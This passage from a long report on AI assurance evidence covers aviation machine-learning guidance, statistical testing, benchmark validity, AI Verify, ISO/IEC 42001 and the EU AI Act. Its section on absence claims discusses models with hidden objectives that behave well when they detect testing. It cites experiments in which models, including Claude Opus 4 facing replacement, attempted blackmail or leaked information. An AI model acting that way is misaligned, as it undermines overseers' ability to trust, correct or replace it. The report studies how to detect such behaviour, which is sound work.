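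In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and automation that may run with no person present. The agency took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). EASA's paper for a conference in Kuala Lumpur that September lists the 2025 proposal and the draft third issue among the agency's recent work, but no final rule (EASA, 2026).

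The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, is writing it as a single document, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 among the standards in development. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that regulators will recognise the finished standard as a means of compliance, which would let developers show that a system meets the rules by following the standard.

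The August 2025 draft covered only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) for models that don't change in service, and only up to level C. A detector that landed an airliner by itself would almost certainly need a higher level, so its developer couldn't use the standard unless other equipment caught the detector's errors.

### AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

Researchers at the University of York took a similar route without tying it to aircraft. They published AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, in 2021. It has six stages:

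| Stage | What the developer does | Main artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assurance scoping | Works out which of the system's safety requirements fall on the learned component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| Safety requirements assurance | Turns these into requirements that a model can meet, such as accuracy and robustness | Machine-learning safety requirements and validation results |
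| Data management | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements with a justification, three datasets and a log of how they came about |
| Model learning | Trains the model and tests it internally | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| Model verification | Tests the model on data withheld from its developers | Verification results and a verification log |
| Model deployment | Integrates the model and tries it in operating scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

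Each stage also produces a written argument for why its artefacts support the safety claim. AMLAS grew out of earlier York work by Picardi and colleagues, which *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) summarises as five phases from requirements to deployment. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists driving systems to which researchers have applied AMLAS or related methods, including an emergency brake for pedestrians and the part of Baidu's Apollo software that predicts where other road users will go.

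The AMLAS stages closely match EASA's, so the two frameworks would generate many of the same records from one project. An applicant under EASA uses the records to show an authority that it has met set objectives, whereas an AMLAS user uses them to build an argument that anyone may read and dispute.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for road vehicles, is like EASA's guidance in that it applies to one industry and builds on that industry's existing safety standards. As in AMLAS, the developer derives safety requirements for the AI component, manages the data through its own life cycle and produces an assurance argument. The specification also covers monitoring after the vehicles are on the road.

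### A runway detector in the rain

An assessor of a runway detector should first check whether its intended operating conditions include rain, because they often don't. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a detector meant for clear daylight, without fog or rain. Bougacha and colleagues also limited their dataset to "optimal weather conditions", partly because some of their image sources can't simulate anything else. The dataset covers 260 airports and is carefully labelled, but it provides no evidence about rain.

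Suppose a developer extends such a dataset to meet a requirement that the detector find the runway in at least 99% of images taken on a normal approach in rain of up to 4 millimetres an hour.

The developer first has to define what counts as rain in a picture. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggest translating weather into image properties such as contrast and brightness, with a range for each and a written justification. The justification matters because dull, hazy pictures could fill the whole range of contrast and brightness without showing a single raindrop on the lens or reflection on wet tarmac. A careful developer would therefore require pictures that show rain, at several intensities and distances. Cappi and colleagues also point out that Toulouse and Montreal have different weather, so the mix may have to vary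 by airport.

The data records list where each picture came from and how it got its label. Flight simulators can produce pictures of rain, but EASA would ideally have real pictures in the test set, supplemented by synthetic ones. Bougacha and colleagues found that misplacing a runway's corner by a few metres makes a label unusable, so they corrected the runway coordinates separately for each image source.

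The developer also has to split the data by whole runway or airport. Pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would put near-copies of training pictures in the data meant for checking the model. Bougacha and colleagues put about half their airports in the training set and the rest in the test set.

The training records add little evidence about rain. They identify the exact version of the model, the data and settings that produced it, and the intermediate results. Their main use is to link the tested model to the installed one.

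Finally, the verification records contain the test results. Suppose the developer tested the detector on 3,900 rain images, 30 from each of 130 airports, and it found the runway in 3,870 of them, or 99.2%. Suppose also that the detector gave the same results on the same images when it ran on the aircraft's own computer.

If the records are accurate, they entitle an assessor to conclude the following:

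- The developer stated a requirement for rain, and specialists reviewed how it was translated into properties of images.
- The training data contained the planned kinds and amounts of rain.
- One identified version of the model found the runway in 99.2% of the rain images in the test set, all from airports absent from its training data.
- The installed version behaved the same way on those images.

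The assessor can't yet conclude from the records that the detector will find 99% of runways in real rain. As with robustness proofs for test photographs, that conclusion requires a statistical estimate, and here the estimate depends on how realistic the developer's rain is. The assessor also can't tell from the records whether 99% is good enough, because that depends on what the rest of the aircraft does when the detector misses a runway.

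The choice of domain can be wrong even when the data fit it. Cappi and colleagues worked out how to check the original LARD dataset against its domain. Two years later, a team that included several of them reported that the dataset's image sampling method had led to unrealistic landing scenarios. The dataset also covered only single-runway airports, although airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Better records showing that the data fit the domain wouldn't have fixed either problem.

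### From a good process to a good product

Aviation's safety record is the best-known evidence that process standards work. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no recorded commercial crash was caused by a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178.

That record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one sensor. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were bad. In 2008, an algorithm in the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 mishandled a rare pattern of false sensor data. The aircraft pitched down twice without a command from the pilots, injuring more than 100 people, but the pilots landed safely, so the incident doesn't count as a crash.

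There is also no comparison group, since no fleet of otherwise identical aircraft flies with carelessly written software. Airliners have backup systems, trained pilots, heavy maintenance and investigators who study each accident, so the record is good evidence that the whole arrangement works. It is much weaker evidence of how much DO-178C contributes, and weaker still for any one of its 71 objectives.

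Critics go further and say that process standards reward paperwork. A company can hold every review meeting and file every form while its engineers miss the fault that matters, and an assessor with limited time may check only that the documents exist. A proposal in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) shows the danger. It would compute a certification score as a weighted sum over development, verification and validation, quality assurance and configuration management. If verification had a weight of 40%, a project with half marks for verification and full marks elsewhere would score 80%, even if the missing marks were for tests in rain. The proposal is for low-criticality uses and includes human oversight of ambiguous cases, but good record-keeping shouldn't be able to offset a dangerous result.

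Defenders of process evidence reply that there is no better option for systematic faults, which come from human mistakes. Each activity in DO-178C blocks a known way for a mistake to get through. Tracing catches forgotten requirements, coverage analysis catches untested branches, and configuration management catches wrong versions before they reach the aircraft. If a team skips one of these activities, the mistakes it is meant to catch can get through, whatever the team's test results.

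This reply seems right, but complete process evidence is still only a moderate reason to trust a product, whereas missing process evidence is a strong reason to distrust one. The team may have done every step and still made a mistake that none of the steps would catch.

The inference is even weaker for machine learning. Reviewers read ordinary code itself at every stage, and DO-178's track record comes from such software. Nobody can usefully read a network's weights, so assessors have to rely more on the data and test results. Learned systems also have no comparable history in airliners.

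The best argument for process records is probably that they make those test results more believable. A score of 99% on rain images means very little if pictures of the same runways were in the training data, or if the developer kept adjusting the model until it passed. An assessor can't detect either problem from the score alone, and needs records of how the developer split the data and how often anyone used the test set.

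The SAE and EUROCAE committee doesn't rely on the inference for the most dangerous functions. Its presentation describes the limit at level C as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

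## What tests and performance measurements show

Process records can show that a developer ran a test fairly, but someone still has to work out how much the result proves. The easiest case is a system that passes every trial. Even ten thousand passes out of ten thousand don't prove that the system never fails.

### How many trials are enough

Let p be a failure rate that a buyer would find unacceptable, such as one failure in a thousand uses. A system that fails at exactly this rate passes any one trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a worse system gets through even less often. The tester wants n to be large enough that an unacceptable system would rarely pass them all. If C is the level of confidence the tester wants, such as 95%, this means

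(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the number of failure-free trials the tester needs:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence and one failure in a thousand, ln(0.05) is −2.9957 and ln(0.999) is −0.0010005, so n is 2,995 after rounding up.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
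| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

At 95% confidence, the number of failure-free trials needed to show that a failure rate is below a given limit is close to three divided by that limit. Demonstrating aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would therefore take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A test plan that allows one failure needs more trials, about 4,740 instead of 2,995 for a limit of one in a thousand.

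Passing a test at "95% confidence" means that a system with an unacceptable failure rate would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of being good enough. To work out that probability, the tester also needs some idea of how common bad systems were before testing.

Under ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft international standard on statistical tests of neural networks (ISO, 2025), the tester sets a critical probability beforehand and counts the network as robust only if the estimated chance of a violation is below that threshold. ISO calls such methods "not sound" because they can't guarantee that a property holds, as a formal proof can. But they can explore far more of the possible inputs and find counterexamples.

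Running three million trials would bankrupt a fuel pump manufacturer, but a software company can often afford it. For AI, it is usually harder to make the trials satisfy the formula's assumptions than to run enough of them.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the system's real use, and that the system doesn't change afterwards.

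Trials aren't independent if they share a cause of failure. A tester might write 300 questions for a chatbot and have a language model reword each one ten times, making 3,000 trials. If the chatbot handles all ten versions of a question alike, the test contains only about 300 independent trials, which rule out a failure rate of 1% but not one of 0.1%. Asking one question 3,000 times would be worse still, since it measures only how often the chatbot answers that question badly.

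A test set can be unrepresentative even when every input in it is realistic. ISO's draft gives the example of a speech recogniser whose developer expects equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the actual speakers are men. If it misunderstands one recording in 100 from men and one in 1,000 from women, the same recogniser has an error rate of 0.55% in the test and 0.82% in use.

Users who want a system to fail are a bigger problem, because they don't choose inputs at random. If one prompt in a million makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions, 100,000 random prompts will probably miss it. An attacker can search for that prompt and post it online, after which the failure rate could be almost anything. Red teaming is a sensible response, but it doesn't measure the failure rate either, because red teams don't choose prompts at random.

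Developers also change AI systems constantly. The old trials didn't test the system with its new weights, new standing instructions or access to a new tool, so strictly the count of trials restarts at zero. ISO's draft recommends a fresh assessment even when a developer only moves a network to hardware that uses different arithmetic. Even an unchanged model can get worse as the world changes, as a spam filter does when spammers change their methods. ISO (2025) calls this concept drift in its published overview of AI testing, and says it is essential to repeat the original model tests periodically.

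The formula also holds only if the grader recognises every failure. Recognising a failure is easy when a car hits a traffic cone and much harder when a chatbot gives subtly wrong medical advice. If the grader misses half the failures at random, the tester needs about 6,000 passes instead of 2,995. If the grader always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of passes will rule that kind out.

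Finally, the reported test must not be the best of many. A system that fails once in a thousand uses still has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 14 versions, all with this failure rate, there is a 51% chance that at least one will pass. Only the process records would show the other 13 tests.

### Whether a test measures the right thing

A test can satisfy all of these assumptions and still mislead people about what the system can do. For example, a developer might conclude that a model gives patients good advice because it answers 98% of the questions in a medical licensing exam correctly. But exam questions include the relevant facts, while patients leave out facts that a good doctor would know to ask about.

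Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly and use questionnaires instead. Researchers also cannot directly observe "reasoning" or "safety" in language models, so they have to infer them from test results.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent review of the problem. Its 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024, and recorded how each benchmark was designed.

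| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defining what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Giving evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Choosing at least some tasks by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Using complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. This problem is common in alignment benchmarks, for concepts such as "harmlessness". Two developers could both report high harmlessness scores while measuring different things.

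The low figure for random sampling matters because the failure-free formula, like any statistical estimate, requires trials that represent a wider set of tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it does with large numbers, which are hard for language models.

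Without statistical tests, people also see differences that may not exist. If one model scores 85% on 200 questions and another scores 88%, the 95% margin of error on the three-point difference is nearly seven points (treating the two scores as independent). The ranking could easily reverse with another 200 questions.

Bean and colleagues apply their own checklist to GSM8K, a well-known set of primary-school mathematics word problems. GSM8K does well in most respects. Its creators said what they were measuring, wrote new problems instead of reusing old ones, had people check them, and repeated their model comparisons several times. They also noticed that a model might reason correctly but get the arithmetic wrong, so they gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have preferred them to build the calculator into the benchmark, so that scores don't depend on each tester's set-up.

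Models do significantly worse on new questions than on benchmark questions of the same kind, probably because the benchmark questions had leaked into their training data. This leakage, called contamination, can happen without anyone cheating, since developers train models on huge amounts of internet text. Even without leaks, researchers who spend years trying to improve on one benchmark will end up with methods suited to it.

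The reviewers conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for primary-school mathematics. They are less sure that solving its word problems shows "logical reasoning", although people have often read the scores that way. The same caution seems right for most benchmarks, because the narrow claim is usually well supported and the support weakens as the claim broadens.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it is only indirect evidence about the private tests that AI developers use when deciding whether to release a model.

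Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) point out in *The Gold in Bias* that an average can also hide how badly a system works for some people. If a system is right for 97% of a group that makes up 90% of its users, and for 77% of everyone else, it is 95% accurate overall. A tester who doesn't split the results by group will miss the difference. Testers must also choose which groups to compare and which measure of fairness to use, and the measures can conflict.

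### AI Verify as a worked example

Singapore's AI Verify combines performance tests with evidence about a company's processes. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and data protection commission launched it as a pilot in May 2022. The framework now belongs to the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA according to the Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). The Foundation extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025.

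The framework starts from 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and social and environmental well-being. Each principle has desired outcomes, each outcome has processes for achieving it, and each process has evidence the company should be able to produce. The version in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 checks, including 17 for safety, 15 for transparency and one for explainability.

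A bank that wanted to assess its customer-service chatbot would come across checks like these two, which paraphrase AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*:

| | Process check | Technical test |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Transparency | Safety |
| Outcome | People whom the system affects can get the information they need about it | The company regularly tests for harms such as made-up facts and toxic language |
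| Process | Write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers | Choose suitable benchmarks, run them along with red teaming, and have the relevant staff decide whether the scores are acceptable |
| Evidence | The policy document | The documented test results |

For each check, the bank answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation. The other 16 safety checks call for documentary evidence, such as a risk assessment or a plan for handling failures.

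The bank can run the technical tests with free software. AI Verify's original toolkit tests traditional models, such as one that scores loan applications, for fairness, explainability and robustness, using only the model's inputs and outputs. Project Moonshot tests applications built on language models. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists five risks that it covers: made-up or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to malicious prompts. One sample question is whether nasi lemak, which is a Malay dish, is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The method includes confidence intervals and a closer look at the failures, which makes it better in this respect than most of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed.

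Under AI Verify, the company's own people, such as the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team, decide what score is acceptable. Two banks could both answer "yes" to the safety test even if one chatbot gives harmful answers ten times as often as the other. A "yes" means that the bank ran tests, kept the results and decided that they were good enough, so anyone who wants to know how safe the chatbot is has to read the results.

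Singapore has been open about the limits of its AI testing. The 2022 launch statement from its digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, explains that the pilot validates developers' claims about their systems but doesn't define ethical standards. It adds that the pilot doesn't guarantee that a tested system "will be free from risks or biases or is completely safe". AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) summed up the lack of ethical standards as "no pass or fail".

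Some of the checks are fairly demanding. A company that buys a model from a vendor should build its own test set to check the vendor's accuracy claim. For experimental systems, the framework even suggests working out each metric's measurement error to demonstrate construct validity. A company would learn a lot about its system by doing all this conscientiously, but it could record the same "yes" answers after doing it carelessly.

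A company can assess its own system or hire someone to do it. The original pilot relied on self-testing, which let companies keep their data and models in-house. In 2025 the Foundation began pairing companies that use generative AI with specialist testers, and it now accredits testing firms for 12 months at a time. That assessment covers only an agreed scope of technical testing at the time of evaluation. It doesn't cover later updates, continued monitoring or differences between deployments, so it doesn't support the assumption that a system stays the same.

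### Claims that something is absent

A single success is enough to show that a model can do something, such as write a working computer virus. Testers have a much harder time showing that a model can't do something, or that it lacks some hidden property.

One reason is that rare successes are easy to miss. If a model manages a dangerous task once in every 200 attempts, a tester who tries ten times has a 95% chance of seeing only failures, and may well report that the model lacks the ability. Someone who tries 1,000 times and can recognise a correct answer will almost certainly get one. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation in which repeated trials showed that the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one attempt.

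A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues when it gets the chance but doesn't reveal. It is even harder to detect by testing, because the model might behave well in almost every test. A model could acquire such a goal if, for example, its training rewarded something slightly different from what the developers intended.

By Bayes' theorem, passing a test is weak evidence that an AI system has no hidden objective if systems with one are almost as likely to pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems have a hidden objective, and a system passes a certain test 95% of the time if it has the objective and 99% of the time if it doesn't. Then 95 of the 100 systems with the objective pass, and so do 891 of the other 900. Of the 986 systems that pass, 95 have the objective, so a pass lowers the probability that a system has it from 10% to 9.6%.

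A failure would be much more informative. Only 14 of the systems fail, and five of those have the objective, so a failure raises the probability to about 36%. The test is therefore worth running, even though a pass isn't reassuring.

The result depends mostly on how often a system with the objective would pass:

| Pass rate with the hidden objective | Pass rate without it | Probability of a hidden objective after a pass |
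|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 99% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 99% | 0.6% |

A hundred passes on the weak test would bring the probability down to about 0.2% if the tests were independent. They would not be independent if the systems that pass do so because they can tell they are being tested and behave well for that reason. A system that recognises one test will probably recognise the next, so the hundredth pass would add hardly any evidence to the first.

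The failure-free formula also doesn't apply when a model can detect tests, because the trials no longer represent real use. The 2,995 passes may show only how the model behaves when it detects a test, but the buyer wants to know how it behaves the rest of the time. More realistic tests would help if the model can't distinguish them from real use, but that is hard to establish.

There is some evidence that current models can tell test settings from real deployment. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which models made this distinction. In the same experiments, models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their employer's. In one widely reported scenario from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4 had access to a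 fictional company's email. It attempted blackmail after learning that an executive was having an affair and that the company planned to replace the model. These experiments show that such behaviour can occur under pressure. They don't show how common hidden objectives are, so the 10% in the calculation is only an illustration.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu, who work at Lexsi Labs, argue in their May 2026 paper that governments are starting to rely on exactly this kind of absence claim. By "behavioural" evidence they mean what a tester can learn from a model's outputs, and by "mechanistic" evidence they mean findings about the computations inside it. They sort claims as follows:

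| Type of claim | Behavioural evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or on failures of robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| A capability is present | Sufficient | Not needed |
| No hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| No deception | Insufficient | Needed |

In the top half of their table, Seth and Sankarapu say that behavioural tests are often adequate for bias, for robustness against specified disturbances and for showing that a capability is present. They name AI Verify as the best example of a framework that limits itself to claims tests can support.

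Even there, "sufficient" is slightly too strong, because of the problems with sampling and construct validity. The table also has no row for the claim that a dangerous capability is absent. Elsewhere in the paper, Seth and Sankarapu list limits on catastrophic capability among the claims that behavioural tests can't verify. That fits the example of the model that succeeds once in 200 attempts. Better testing can reduce the uncertainty about capabilities, but it may not do the same for hidden objectives.

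To see how far governments depend on such claims, Seth and Sankarapu compiled 21 governance instruments. Seventeen are laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions since 2019, and four are included for comparison, one of them a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. For each instrument, they estimated how much access to an AI system its accepted evidence assumes, on a five-step scale from querying the model to a state's legal power to inspect it. They then compared this with the access that independent evaluators can usually get. The difference is the "audit gap".

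A green rating means evaluators already have enough access, amber means special arrangements could close the gap, and red means the necessary access isn't in use at scale. Of the 21 instruments, 16 were rated amber and three red. AI Verify was the only one rated green, and only for some of its claims. A United Nations resolution got no colour.

The inventory's colour coding is less objective than it looks. Seth and Sankarapu describe it as partly normative, since they had to judge what access an evaluator should be able to get. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also count four red rows in their discussion, but the inventory has only three.

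The coding of California's SB-53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report on catastrophic risks, illustrates the difficulty. Seth and Sankarapu assign the law the same kinds of access as South Korea's AI law, queries and documents, yet they mark California red and South Korea amber. They mark California red because they think its law presupposes claims that nobody can verify with that access, such as the absence of hidden objectives. But by their own account the law asks for reports on risk assessment and incidents, and they infer the demand for proof that no hidden objective exists.

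Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge a version of this objection. Regulators often ask companies to document a careful process because they know that nobody can verify the outcome, and on that reading part of the gap is deliberate. Seth and Sankarapu reply that for the most serious risks, the legal texts still claim more than such a process can deliver. The inventory doesn't really settle this, because the answer depends on how one reads each law. Their argument about evidence is stronger and doesn't depend on the inventory. If a model that hides a property produces the same outputs in every test as a model without it, no set of test results can distinguish the two.

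### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want lawmakers to distinguish claims that tests can support from claims about hidden properties. They also propose a voluntary pilot in which developers would supply three kinds of evidence from inside a model, on top of ordinary test scores:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values and predicts whether something is going on, such as the model recognising a dangerous request.
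- In activation patching, researchers replace some of those internal values with values from a different input and see whether the behaviour changes. This helps to show which parts of the model cause it.
- A before-and-after comparison checks whether the relevant internal structure appeared during safety training, as it should if that training produced the behaviour.

An independent verifier would repeat the analysis in a secure computing environment to keep the developer's weights secret. An outside body would set minimum results in advance, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the analysis failed. The pilot specifies what auditors would do with access to a model's internals, but the broader question of how much access they should have is disputed.

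Probes could greatly change the Bayesian calculation. Seth and Sankarapu cite work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes flagged 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios and 1% of honest ones. If a tester thinks a response has a 10% chance of being deceptive and the probe doesn't flag it, the probability falls to 0.6% or less, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. However, these rates apply to single responses in scenarios where the researchers knew which ones were deceptive. Nobody knows the corresponding rates for a real hidden objective in a new model.

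Researchers can test detection more directly by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking others to find it. In one such experiment, by Marks and colleagues, teams with access to the model's data and tools for examining its internals did materially better than a team that lacked the data and some of the tools. This is encouraging, but the difference in data access makes it hard to say how much the tools contributed. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

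One objection to the proposal is that some tools for interpreting models are fragile or do no better than crude baselines, as other studies have found. A probe can also work reliably without tracking the property that matters, and a developer could train a model so that its probe results look good. Seth and Sankarapu say "the strongest objection" is that their proposal would replace one kind of weak assurance with another. They respond by requiring the three kinds of evidence to agree, but agreement helps less if one training process can distort all three.

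Other researchers propose avoiding the problem with safeguards that limit the damage even if the model has bad intentions. Seth and Sankarapu consider this approach complementary because it supports a claim about the safeguards rather than the model.

A more basic difficulty is that the pilot is limited to claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", which a verifier can check on a set of held-out examples. Seth and Sankarapu give the example of a model that refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. That would be valuable to know, but the pilot can't cover a claim such as "the model has no hidden objective", because no set of examples would settle it. The pilot is also not yet feasible for the largest models. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small-scale patching are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, while full patching on models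 above 405 billion remains an aspiration.

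## What evidence about an organisation's governance shows

A test result applies to one version of an AI system, and developers may replace that version within months. Customers and regulators therefore also ask who at the company decides that a model is ready for release, how staff look for risks, and what they do when something goes wrong. A company can answer by having an outside body certify its management system. The main standard for such certificates in AI is ISO/IEC 42001.

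### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and its customers have started asking for the certificate.

The firm first sets the scope, meaning the activities and parts of the business that the management system will cover. It has a lot of freedom in this choice, and might include the ranking software but leave out a chatbot it's still developing. The auditors won't examine anything outside the scope.

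Staff then assess the risks by listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how serious each problem is, and comparing the results with limits the firm has set for itself. One risk is that the software ranks women below equally qualified men. The standard also requires an impact assessment, which covers the consequences for people outside the firm, such as the applicants.

Next, the firm chooses its controls, the measures that keep the risks within those limits. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls for areas such as data quality, testing and suppliers. In a "statement of applicability", the firm records which controls it uses, which it leaves out, and why. For data quality, it might require an engineer to check every new set of training data for differences between men and women.

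After the firm has run the system for a while and audited itself, the certifier's auditors read the documents to see whether the firm is ready. They return later to check whether people do what the documents describe. An auditor might ask for the data check from the March release, see who signed it, and interview that engineer about what happens when a check fails. If the auditors are satisfied, the certifier issues a certificate, normally for three years with at least one follow-up audit a year.

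Auditors can read only a sample of the records. Suppose the firm changed its software 400 times last year and skipped the required risk review for 20 of them. An auditor who checks 20 changes at random has about a 35% chance of picking none of the unreviewed changes.

A bigger limitation is that the standard sets no maximum for the difference between men and women, or for any other kind of harm. As with AI Verify, the company decides what is acceptable, so two firms that tolerate very different amounts of bias can hold the same certificate.

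### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

A certificate is weak evidence if the auditors don't understand AI or helped design the system they are judging. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, addresses both problems and adds rules about AI to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025).

The certifier must not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also must not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections". Its auditors may point out where a client could improve, as long as they don't recommend a particular solution.

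Each auditor needs an education equivalent to a university degree, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training. The auditor must also have spent at least ten days on management system audits, or taken part in three such audits, within the past five years. The team as a whole must cover the client's technical field, such as image recognition.

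These requirements seem reasonable for the applicant-ranking firm but are fairly low for a company that trains the most advanced models, because someone with one year of AI experience may struggle to judge whether that company's account of its safety tests makes sense. Experience was also scarce when the rules came out. Until the end of 2027 at the latest, a lead auditor can count three information-security audits in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

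A certifier can audit a client without seeing all of its confidential material. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. One certified developer may therefore have shown the auditors its code while another refused, and the certificate doesn't have to record the difference.

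The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The applicant-ranking firm can truthfully advertise a certified management system, but it can't put the certificate on its software to imply that someone has approved the rankings. A customer who wants to know what the auditors checked can ask for the scope and the statement of applicability.

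### The NIST framework

NIST, the American government's standards institute, offers broadly similar advice in its AI Risk Management Framework but doesn't issue certificates. It published version 1.0 in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework.

Version 1.0 divides the work into four functions:

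- **Govern:** set policies and make particular people responsible for risks.
- **Map:** work out how people will use the system and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test the system and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and respond to them.

The NIST framework is voluntary, and a company can adopt as much of it as it likes. A company that says it "follows NIST" is making a first-party claim, so a customer would have to ask which of the recommended actions it took and what the results were. The advice can still be useful, particularly for a small team that wants a sensible list of things to do and doesn't need to convince outsiders.

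### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory. The provider (usually the developer) of a system that the Act classes as high-risk must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including hiring, education and border control, so the applicant-ranking software counts. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or helps to keep safe, a regulated product listed in Annex I, such as a medical device.

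For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses itself through a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. This is a first-party assessment, but authorities can later investigate the declaration and fine a provider whose system doesn't comply.

Other cases require assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved for the purpose. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) explains that a notified body examines the technical documentation and may demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. This goes well beyond an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which doesn't require the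 auditors to test any product.

Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli work for BSI, Britain's national standards body, which also sells assessments. They claim in their presentation that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. This is wrong because they overlook internal control.

Products covered by Annex I of the AI Act go through the assessment their own safety laws already require, with the Act's requirements added. Some manufacturers had hoped a product would stop counting as high-risk if they applied official standards and assessed it themselves. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the European Commission rejected that interpretation in May 2026.

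Whichever procedure applies, Article 17 of the Act requires the provider to have a quality management system. The provider must write down how it will comply with the law, design and test each system, manage data, monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents.

None of these duties binds providers of high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for uses in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for products in Annex I by a year, to 2 August 2028. Its preamble gives late technical standards and slow preparations for conformity assessment in the member states as the reasons. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

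### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

The first of the late standards, EN 18286, covers the quality management system. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as applying to providers of AI systems in any sector.

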